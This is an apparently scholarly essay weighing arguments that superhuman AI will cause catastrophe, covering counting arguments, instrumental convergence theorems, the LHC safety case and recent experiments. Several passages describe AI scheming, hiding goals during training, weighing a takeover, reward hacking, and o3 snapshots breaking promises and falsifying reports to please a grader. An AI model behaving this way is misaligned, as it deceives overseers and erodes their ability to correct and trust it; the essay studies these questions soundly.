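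The commenter is probably right about the count, and the author is right that a count doesn't give a probability. The lottery works because the organizers designed the draw to give each ticket the same chance. Nobody designed AI training to give each goal the same chance. If g is the share of possible goals that are good for humans, and training is w times as likely to produce a typical good goal as a typical bad one, then

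P(good goal) = (g × w) / (g × w + 1 − g)

If g is one in a million and w is 1, the AI has a one in a million chance of getting a good goal, as in the lottery. If w is a million, the chance is about 50%, and if w is a hundred million, it is about 99%. We can work out from the count how strongly training has to favor good goals, but we can't tell whether it does without knowing more about training.

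### The comparison with addition

Training routinely does far better than a factor of a hundred million. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives the example of a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and researchers trained the network on only 992 problems. The number of different rules that give the right answer to all 992 has about 430 million digits. The share of those rules that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Counting therefore predicts that the network will memorize its 992 answers and fail at nearly everything else, but such networks in fact learn to add.

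Belrose and Pope cite researchers who built such bad networks deliberately, training them to do almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoided these networks, even though they were usually close to the ones it finds.

Several commenters replied that this refutes only a crude count. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, and many more settings of those numbers produce a simple rule than a complicated one. Addition is a simple rule, so someone who counts settings instead of rules will correctly predict that the network learns to add. On this view, we should weight each possible goal by how strongly training favors it, and most of the weight may still fall on goals we wouldn't want.

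There are two reasons to fear that it would. The simplest goal that fits the training may not be the one the developers intended. And an AI that could plan ahead might do well in training whatever its goal was, because giving the trainers the answers they want would help it get released and pursue that goal later. Developers could then learn little from good results about the AI's goal. A network that adds numbers doesn't plan, so its success doesn't address this worry.

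Once we weight the goals, though, it is unclear what counting them adds. Another commenter gave the example of a bent coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the right figure is close to 60%, because the evidence heavily favors a few guesses. The same commenter described an AI that was supposed to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level but learned to run to the right instead. The researchers fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels. An enormous number of strange goals would also have fitted the new training, but the AI learned to go for the coin.

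Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction. They conclude that the chance of AIs spontaneously scheming, or pretending to share our aims while secretly pursuing others, is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it, so such a low number also requires positive reasons to think scheming unlikely. They offer a few, but only briefly. One is that training favors networks whose behavior changes little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with pursuing its own aims. That may be true of today's training methods, but it is weak support for 0.1%. Scheming is also only one route to catastrophe.

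### How well developers can aim

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there could be eight purple whales if the forces steering the world were directed at producing them. AI developers are trying to produce AI that does what people want, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise, that developers have little control over the result.

*The Problem*, by MIRI, defends that premise by arguing that developers can reward behavior but have no method for putting a particular goal into the system or checking that it is there. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favored humans who passed on their genes. Humans ended up wanting other things, such as sweet and fatty food, a taste that once led them to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food. An AI might similarly end up wanting something that matched its developers' wishes only under training conditions. MIRI adds that developers would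 have to succeed on the first critical try, because a superhuman AI with the wrong goal would resist attempts to change it.

The comparison with evolution is suggestive, but developers can test an AI and retrain it, whereas evolution had no way to detect that people had started eating junk food or to correct for it. Testing and retraining help only with faults developers can find, so how much they help depends on how well an AI could hide its goals.

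The target may also be wider than the whale example suggests. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values differ, so human values are a region rather than a single point. Most of us could live with a future shaped by a decent stranger's values. An AI's values would only have to fall somewhere in that region, and even an AI that is misaligned by some definitions could meet that standard. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Such an AI would have a goal its developers didn't intend, but it would hardly threaten humanity.

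Grace also answers Yudkowsky's claim that leaving out a single human value could ruin the future. He imagined an AI that didn't understand boredom and so repeated the same perfect moment forever. Grace compares leaving out boredom to drawing a face without a nose. A child might do that when drawing from memory, but AI systems that have learned from photographs almost never do. She suspects people would leave out boredom if they tried to write their values down, but an AI learning from many examples probably wouldn't.

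The example of picture generators is a good reply to anyone who thinks human values are too complicated for an AI to learn. But we only want a picture generator to produce pictures, and we can check those by looking at them. A superhuman AI could understand what people value without caring about it, as MIRI says of an AI that passes an ethics test. Thorstad asked an OpenAI model whether it would give every living person tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. An AI that only knew which answer people expected would also refuse, so the refusal doesn't show that the model shares our values.

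The narrow-target argument therefore shows that catastrophe is possible, and that a good outcome would need some cause, such as successful training. It makes catastrophe likely only for someone who already has grounds to think that developers are bad at hitting the target. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. To agree with them on the basis of this argument, a person would have to believe that training has less than a 10% chance of hitting the target, and no way of counting goals can justify that figure.

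### From a strange goal to a dangerous one

Training that misses its target might still produce an AI with a harmless-seeming goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom (2012), who gives this example in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that such an AI could be dangerous anyway. It would have reason to stay switched on, keep its goal from changing, improve its own mind and technology, and gather resources, because all of these help with almost any goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.

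The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had published the idea in 2008, using the term "basic drives" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He noted that most people have good reason to file their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. The thesis assumes only that an AI is good at working out what would help it, not that it has animal instincts.

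As a case for alarm, the argument runs:

1. A superhuman AI will probably have a goal that extends well into the future.
2. Survival, resources and freedom from interference would help it achieve almost any such goal.
3. It will therefore probably pursue them.
4. Unless its goal includes human interests, it will probably pursue them far enough to take control from humans.

Conclusion: unless its goal includes human interests, a superhuman AI will probably cause a catastrophe.

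Grace doubts the first premise. Many useful AI systems might have only short-term goals, like a person who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them and so has no reason to stop and raise money for chess lessons. Others might not have goals in a strong sense, and behave like an elaborate thermostat that reacts to each situation without looking for new ways to keep the room warm. MIRI replies that solving hard problems over long periods requires an AI to keep pursuing an objective whatever gets in the way, and that customers will pay for AI that can do this. That seems right about projects lasting months or years, but an AI that keeps working until it finishes a two-year project may not care at all about what happens in the year after.

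### A theorem about keeping options open

The second premise has mathematical support. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move between a limited number of states. In their model, a goal is a reward function, which gives every state a score. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

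POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the score of the state s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total score an agent can get starting from s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later scores, and E is the average over the possible goals. Subtracting R(s) means an agent gets no credit for where it already is, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

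A small example shows why most goals favor keeping options open. A robot has to press one of two buttons. The first switches it off permanently. The second opens a door to three rooms, and the robot can then choose any one to stay in forever. Suppose its goal gives each of these four end states a value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the one the robot values most. Three of the four are behind the door, so opening it is the best choice with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms, the probability would be 99%.

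Turner and colleagues don't need to assume that the values are independent. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its scores among the states. Four different scores can go to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them, again 3/4, the highest score is behind the door. More generally, they prove that if one choice leads to a set of long-run outcomes that contains a copy of the set another choice leads to, then at least half of the shuffles of any reward function make the first choice at least as good for an agent that cares about its average score in the long run. They apply a version of the result to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's normal scoring.

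The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice and that the environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. No real AI meets these conditions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the first condition and proved similar results for a wide range of imperfect ways of making decisions.

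The more important assumption is that every shuffle counts equally. Developers choose what to reward, look at the result and train again, so trained systems aren't random draws. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they warn that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking. Suppose training has a 90% chance of making the robot value being switched off on request above everything else, and a 10% chance of leaving it with random values. The robot then opens the door with probability 7.5% if there are three rooms behind it, and still only 9.9% if there are 99. The probability depends mostly on how reliable the training is, which the theorem doesn't address.

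Thorstad makes this point with the example of helping an old lady cross the street. He could also rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values he puts on these four outcomes, most of the results would favor a crime. But that doesn't mean he could easily have been a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make that any more likely. In his view, something similar is true of a superhuman AI that is at all good at learning values.

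He also describes a way to exploit the theorem by replacing the robot's single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the robot can move between but never leave. There it does something harmless, like counting sheep. Dreamland contains far more end states than the three rooms do, so the theorem implies that most goals favor going there. If that correctly predicts how real AI would behave, we have an easy way to make AI safe. If it doesn't, the reason is presumably that a clever robot would see that all the states in Dreamland amount to the same thing. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will choose, outside Dreamland as well as inside it. Counting states has the same problem as listing futures or picking random lines.

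### What power costs

The third premise infers what an AI would pursue from what would help it. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

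Gallow also proves that an AI with random desires, making a single choice between two acts, is just as likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the robot's 3/4, because the robot gets to choose again after opening the door. If the door led to a room picked by chance, Gallow's result would apply, and the robot would be as likely to prefer the off button as the door. Gallow agrees that agents with random desires lean toward acts that give them more choices later. He finds two other tendencies, toward keeping their present desires and toward leaving less to chance. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the first of these, arguing that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The second doesn't clearly favor the items on Bostrom's list. For example, an AI that improved its own mind might leave more to chance, since it couldn't know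 what its smarter self would choose. Gallow concludes that his results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

A penalty for opening the door can change the robot's choice considerably. If the values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a penalty of 0.25 lowers the probability that the robot should open the door from 75% to 50%, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to about 27%. Adding rooms raises the probability only up to a point. With a penalty of 0.25, even 99 rooms raise it to just 74%.

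Some people reply that seizing power would have only small downsides for a superhuman AI. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the AI wants. He is right that the goal matters, but so does ability. Suppose an AI wants to have calculated as many digits of pi as possible by some date. It can start now, or it can first spend ten years taking over enough computers to triple its speed. If it is certain to succeed, the takeover is worthwhile only if the date is more than 15 years away. If it has a 50% chance of success and people will switch it off if it fails, the date has to be more than 30 years away. If its chance of success is one in three or lower, the takeover is never worthwhile. So the inference that an AI would seek power because power is useful is safest for an AI with very long-term goals and a good chance of winning.

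Some tasks don't require a takeover. Turner and colleagues mention that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an AI turning the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An AI proved it in November 2026 without doing so. This is weak evidence, since that AI probably had no way of taking over the planet. But it shows that a goal can be easier to reach than people expect, in which case extra resources add little.

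### How much power an AI would seek

Thorstad's main objection is that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to cause a catastrophe. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Few people would seriously harm others to gain great power, and hardly any want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country that seeks power needn't try to wipe out its rivals, because it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

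These comparisons support the "unless" in the fourth premise. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values, and the narrow-target argument was about whether an AI would have any. An AI that cared only about digits of pi would have no scruples, though a low chance of success might still deter it. An AI that cared about people even a little might leave them a good deal of freedom when doing so barely interfered with its other goals. Instrumental convergence alone therefore can't show that an AI would be ruthless.

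Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replying to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He too considers agents with random goals. He proves that an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and something more. If the position improves the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

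But real choices usually open some options and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which position gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first position, and an agent that likes only one does better in the second. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can always predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose.

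An important exception is an agent that could bring about almost any outcome it liked. It would be in a better position than almost any other, whatever it wanted. So the thesis predicts most about an AI that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It predicts much less about an AI that is one of many powerful actors, because seeking power would then be risky and would close off other things it might want. Power also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each could have any topping just by asking. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power tends to limit another's.

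Tarsney's results and the theorem support the conclusion that catastrophe is likely if a superhuman AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power and has long-term goals that leave out human interests. Without those conditions, instrumental convergence shows only that catastrophe is possible. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that it will be hard to give them good ones.

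The two structural arguments also don't count as independent evidence for alarm. The first is about whether an AI would get a goal that leaves people out, and the second is about what it would do if it had one, so we multiply their probabilities. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance should put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 25%, which is far above most forecasters' estimates. To reach 90%, they would need to be about 95% sure of each step, which would take much better evidence than either argument provides about training and about how much power a superhuman AI could get.

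## Whether structural arguments still depend on intuition

When people can't trust their intuition about something, they can sometimes use an argument instead. The narrow-target argument and instrumental convergence are attempts to do this for superhuman AI, and whether they succeed depends on what supports their premises. Physicists faced a similar problem in 2008, when some people feared that a new particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, and their answer is an example of a good replacement for intuition.

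### The collider safety case

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Critics worried that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet. Nobody has reliable intuitions about microscopic black holes, but Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, argued that similar collisions had already happened naturally without destroying the planet. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, and some of them collide with far more energy than the LHC's protons do.

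They estimate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned lifetime. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHCs, and the Sun, which has a much larger surface, has survived the equivalent of about a billion.

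There is a gap in this comparison. A cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still, so anything the collision creates keeps moving very fast, and a tiny black hole might fly straight through the Earth without doing any harm. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole created there could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged the difference and gave several further arguments:

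1. On the standard theory of gravity, the LHC can't make black holes at all. Only some speculative theories with extra dimensions allow it.
2. Any black hole it did make should evaporate almost immediately. Most physicists accept the theory behind this, although nobody has observed the process directly.
3. A black hole that somehow lasted would normally have an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and both are still here.
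4. If black holes were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter for billions of years or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are so dense that they would stop even fast black holes, and astronomers can see many old ones.

Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. For this reason, Ord and colleagues use a closely related paper by the physicists Giddings and Mangano as an example of how to argue that a risk is small.

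Even this safety case had weak points. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, criticizes the official report for going considerably further than Giddings and Mangano, whose argument depended on eight particular white dwarfs. A committee at CERN, which runs the LHC, then called the report's case "proof".

Physicists had also made a mistake in the safety case for an earlier American collider by counting the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. Even if the collisions usually destroyed planets, any observers would be on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Old white dwarfs are better evidence in this respect, because we could have existed to notice their absence.

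### Comparing the AI arguments

The collider case was strong because it relied on well-tested physical laws, a natural experiment, and several arguments that were each sufficient on their own.

The structural arguments for alarm have some mathematics behind them, but the theorem about keeping options open applies to a trained AI only if training is enough like shuffling rewards. We have to judge whether it is, because we have no tested law to settle the question.

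We also have no natural experiment for superhuman AI. Evolution produced one species with human-level intelligence, by a process quite different from AI training. Developers have trained a huge number of AI systems, but these are less capable than superhuman AI would be, so we have to extrapolate from them to a more extreme case. Physicists assessing the LHC's safety could avoid this problem because many cosmic rays are more energetic than the LHC's protons.

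Unlike the arguments for the LHC's safety, these two also can't back each other up if one fails, because catastrophe by this route requires both to be right.

Arguments that an AI system is safe don't do much better by these standards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that safety researchers have to show the absence of any unacceptable failure, and can't test a system until it causes a catastrophe. Navaie checked ten papers on making AI do what people intend and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, but independent checks are clearly not the norm.

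In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine Yudkowsky and Soares's argument using a method engineers use to justify the safety of critical systems. Part of the method is to list every simplification and ask whether it is true enough for the decision at hand. They conclude that where uncertainty is very high, the supporting evidence may itself consist of structural and theoretical arguments, which then need their own connection to facts. This requirement seems right. Treating an AI's goal as a random draw is a simplification, and people who use it should say why it is close enough to the truth. At present, many of them would have to rely on intuition to do so.

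### Hanson's demand for tests on familiar cases

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent new theories and concepts, which he called abstractions. As a general rule for arguments that go beyond our experience, he wanted people to test abstractions "near", on subjects they know well, before applying them "far", where they know little. For example, if an astronomer explains the great voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter, we should ask where nearby we could find or make some.

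This is similar to the domain argument, but it is about theories instead of intuitions. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson wrote that everything is new to us at some point and we always make sense of new things with abstractions collected from old ones. He didn't mean that people should give up on unfamiliar subjects.

One of Yudkowsky's two main replies was to ask how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to predict them well. His rule can therefore leave people without a usable theory just when something important is about to happen, but that doesn't make an untested theory any more reliable.

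Yudkowsky's other reply was that several abstractions can pass the same test. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip has grown at a steady exponential rate. This could be a law about the passage of time, about rising investment, or about how much thinking researchers do. All three versions fit the past, but they give different predictions if the researchers are programs running on the latest chips, because faster chips then speed up the researchers too. Testing Moore's law on the past doesn't show which version to use for that case.

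Hanson answered that he relied, where possible, on ideas from fields such as growth economics, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking them against data. Yudkowsky then objected that one of Hanson's own models, which adapted growth economics to an economy with machine workers, left out the possibility of workers who think faster than humans. He asked how many changes someone could make to a tested model before it became untested. Hanson replied that the model's single quantity of labor already covered how fast workers think, among other things. He didn't offer a general criterion, and it is hard to see what one would look like. Deciding whether a new case is similar enough to the old ones requires the same kind of judgment that the domain argument gives us reason to distrust.

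Hanson also made an objection that applies to counting arguments. He imagined a start-up that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them predict either very slow or explosive growth. The founders conclude that even a small chance of explosive growth makes the company a great investment. Hanson answered that very few companies grow explosively, however many models predict it. Yudkowsky said that some do, including Microsoft and Google. Both are right, since Google's success shows that explosive growth is possible but not that the next start-up is likely to achieve it.

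Instrumental convergence passes Hanson's test only in a mild form. People, companies and charities with very different aims usually want money, but as Thorstad points out, hardly anyone wants to rule the world. The evidence for the narrow-target argument is more mixed. The coin-collecting AI learned the wrong goal, but a small change to its training fixed the problem.

Hanson repeated his demand in a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, and called it his main criticism of discussions about AI risk. He also suggested listening to older scholars who know many fields. One reader agreed that people should vet abstractions more, but replied that trusting such scholars isn't vetting. Scholars like that, the reader said, ran medicine before the twentieth century and got most of it wrong. The reader thought the only cure was a closer connection to things people can check, such as experimental data and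 mathematical proofs. Einstein seems to have needed data too. According to a comment on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*, he spent more than a year on a wrong path toward his theory of gravity, and came back partly because his calculations didn't fit Mercury's orbit. The commenter adds that physicists get much of their data without having to work for it, while people working on AI safety don't.

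### Amodei on first-principles pessimism

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). As he understands the usual argument for alarm, developers train an AI on many different tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and so the AI learns to seek power in general and eventually takes it from humans. He objects that people mistake this "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof.

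His main example of a hidden assumption is that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that a model picks up many humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from the vast amount of human writing it first learns from. Later training seems mostly to select among these rather than give the model a new goal.

He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic told a version of its model Claude not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model cheated, then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling the model that it should cheat whenever it could because cheating would help them understand the tasks. That result would have been hard to guess, since someone reasoning from incentives alone might have expected that permission to cheat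 would make the misbehavior worse.

Amodei says that people who don't build AI systems every day greatly underestimate how often neat stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. He is claiming expert intuition, and the claim meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well, because he has made many guesses about AI systems over more than a decade and seen the results. His experience is a good reason to listen to him about how hard current systems are to predict, but it doesn't include superhuman AI. He also has a commercial interest in people not believing that his products will inevitably kill them.

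Amodei's criticism works best against people who think catastrophe is certain, since an argument can fall well short of proof and still justify a credence of 20% or 30%. He himself emphasizes that unpredictability doesn't make AI safe, and he accepts what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimistic view. In this version, AI systems develop many strange behaviors, some of which will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. For example, a model might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat everyone else. He thinks misalignment is a real risk that is hard to address, but not inevitable, or even probable, from first principles.

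The moderate version is still a structural argument, because it relies on general features such as intelligence, persistence and poor control, and Amodei says it needs no specific story. Its weak point is that the risk depends on several fractions that nobody knows for superhuman AI. Suppose 10% of strange behaviors are persistent, 10% of those are destructive, and developers fail to catch 10% of those. Then one strange behavior in a thousand is persistent, destructive and goes uncaught. If each fraction is 30%, the figure is 27 in a thousand. The argument therefore supports concern but doesn't establish how much.

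### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford describes another way arguments can go wrong when we have little experience, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every alternative they can think of. This is reliable only if the truth is among the theories they considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence just as well and that later scientists accepted.

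Ord and colleagues give two examples of calculations that left out something important. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, about a hundred times too young. He didn't allow for heat from radioactive decay, because radioactivity hadn't been discovered. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, even though they knew the general theory well and knew that the stakes were high.

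Alarmists often argue by elimination too. They go through the known methods of giving an AI good goals, find a flaw in each, and conclude that developers will fail. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% if nobody finds a better method, and the chance that researchers will find one that works at 20%. If the new method would remove the risk completely, their overall estimate should be 76%.

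The same problem affects arguments for safety. A company might list five ways its AI could cause a catastrophe and show that each has a probability of at most 0.1%, for a total of at most 0.5%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the list leaves out something important, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. That adds 1%, so most of the risk comes from something that isn't on the list.

Cosmic rays are such good evidence that particle colliders are safe partly because using them doesn't require a complete list of possible dangers. If collisions at these energies could destroy a planet by some means no physicist has imagined, we would expect to see planets and stars that cosmic rays had already destroyed. The exception is a danger that only slow particles cause, which physicists had to address separately. AI developers have no comparable evidence about dangers nobody has imagined.

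An unknown danger can kill people who never thought of it, but an unknown training method can't help until somebody invents it, which may happen too late. However, there may also be reasons for safety that don't depend on anyone discovering them. Training might favor decent goals for a reason nobody has noticed, or taking over the world might be harder than anybody thinks. So the difference between unknown dangers and unknown remedies doesn't show that unconceived possibilities favor alarm overall.

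### An experiment on pleasing the grader

Experiments can now help answer some questions that intuition can't. Some concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores its attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, we can't tell the two apart by watching the model.

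In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that does what OpenAI's leadership wants. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If each copy's behavior follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is reward-seeking. They used training rather than stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test and answer accordingly.

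Most of their tests used harmless habits in writing computer code, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They measured how far a model sides with the grader as

gap = logit(r₁) − logit(r₂), where logit(r) = ln(r / (1 − r))

Here r₁ is how often the model shows a habit when the grader supposedly wants it and the other party doesn't, and r₂ is how often it does when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. They used this scale instead of subtracting the percentages because a habit that already appears 98% of the time has almost no room to rise.

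To check the method, the researchers first trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method identified the right party in most tests, although the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers then studied four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in favor of the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

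Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the task.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader wanted the task done, the odds of a broken promise roughly doubled in the early snapshot and rose almost 70-fold in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat for higher scores. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.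 In the same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

These results support the narrow-target argument's premise that developers have little control over which goal an AI gets, since OpenAI didn't set out to build a model that breaks promises whenever it thinks a grader would approve. But they also weaken the argument's inference that the goal will therefore be nearly random, because the late snapshot was moving toward something quite specific and closely connected to its training.

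The experiment provides less evidence about instrumental convergence, because a model might pursue high scores for their own sake or to protect some other goal, and the method can't distinguish the two. A model protecting another goal would be more worrying, because it would have a reason to stop behaving well once graders had no power over it. Applying the results to superhuman AI requires assuming that developers will train it similarly and that safety training won't remove the tendency. It also requires guessing what a reward-seeker would do if there were no grader, or if it could seize control of the grader.

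### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model, in which reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided training is varied enough.

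Suppose developers can run 1,000 rounds of practice, and each success makes the strategy behind it 1% more common. Reward-seeking works in every environment, but it starts out a thousand times rarer than any of the tricks that work in only one. If all the practice takes place in one environment, reward-seeking and the trick for that environment grow at the same rate, so reward-seeking stays a thousand times rarer. If the developers divide the practice among ten environments, each trick grows for only 100 rounds while reward-seeking grows for all 1,000, so reward-seeking ends up nearly eight times as common as any one trick.

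This supports part of the usual argument for instrumental convergence, namely that training on many tasks teaches an AI strategies that help with all of them. But an AI learns to gain power this way only if doing so helps in its training environments, and a model fixing small errors in a program may have no power to gain.

Doing what the developers want is also a strategy that works everywhere, provided the graders are accurate. If it starts out as common as reward-seeking and the graders never make mistakes, the two grow equally in the example above. If the graders reward the wrong thing in 10% of the rounds, reward-seeking ends up 2.7 times as common. So varied training is a reason for alarm mainly when graders are inaccurate, and developers can improve them. For superhuman AI, developers would also have to work out how people can grade work they can't fully understand.

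### Evidence that developers have some control

Other recent experiments weaken the premise that developers have little control. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehavior to about zero in a test using fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training the models directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits. So good behavior can carry over to new situations, but whether it does depends on the training method, and a good test score alone doesn't show that it has.

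A reward-seeking model might also do well on such a test if it thought that graders wanted ethical behavior. Researchers could check this by applying Højmark and colleagues' method to a model with the new training. If the model behaved the same when it believed that graders rewarded something else, that would be much better evidence that the training had changed its goals. It still wouldn't show that the goals would survive in a far more capable AI with far more opportunity to act on them.

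Comparing how often different models cheat could provide another test. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. If one company's models hardly ever cheated and another's cheated most of the time, then training would not inevitably produce cheating, and developers' choices would probably matter a lot. But the most careless developer might matter more than the average one. To infer anything about superhuman AI, we would also have to assume that whatever makes a model cheat on a task is related to whatever would make it try to take control.

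### From present systems to superhuman ones

All of these experiments bear on superhuman AI only if findings about present systems carry over to it, and for now people mostly have to judge that by intuition. Suppose someone has a credence of 50% in the claim that developers won't be able to control a superhuman AI's goals, and then sees an experimental result that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they are sure that the result carries over, they should raise their credence to 67%. If they think there is only a 50% chance that it carries over, and that otherwise it is no evidence either way, they should raise it to about 58%.

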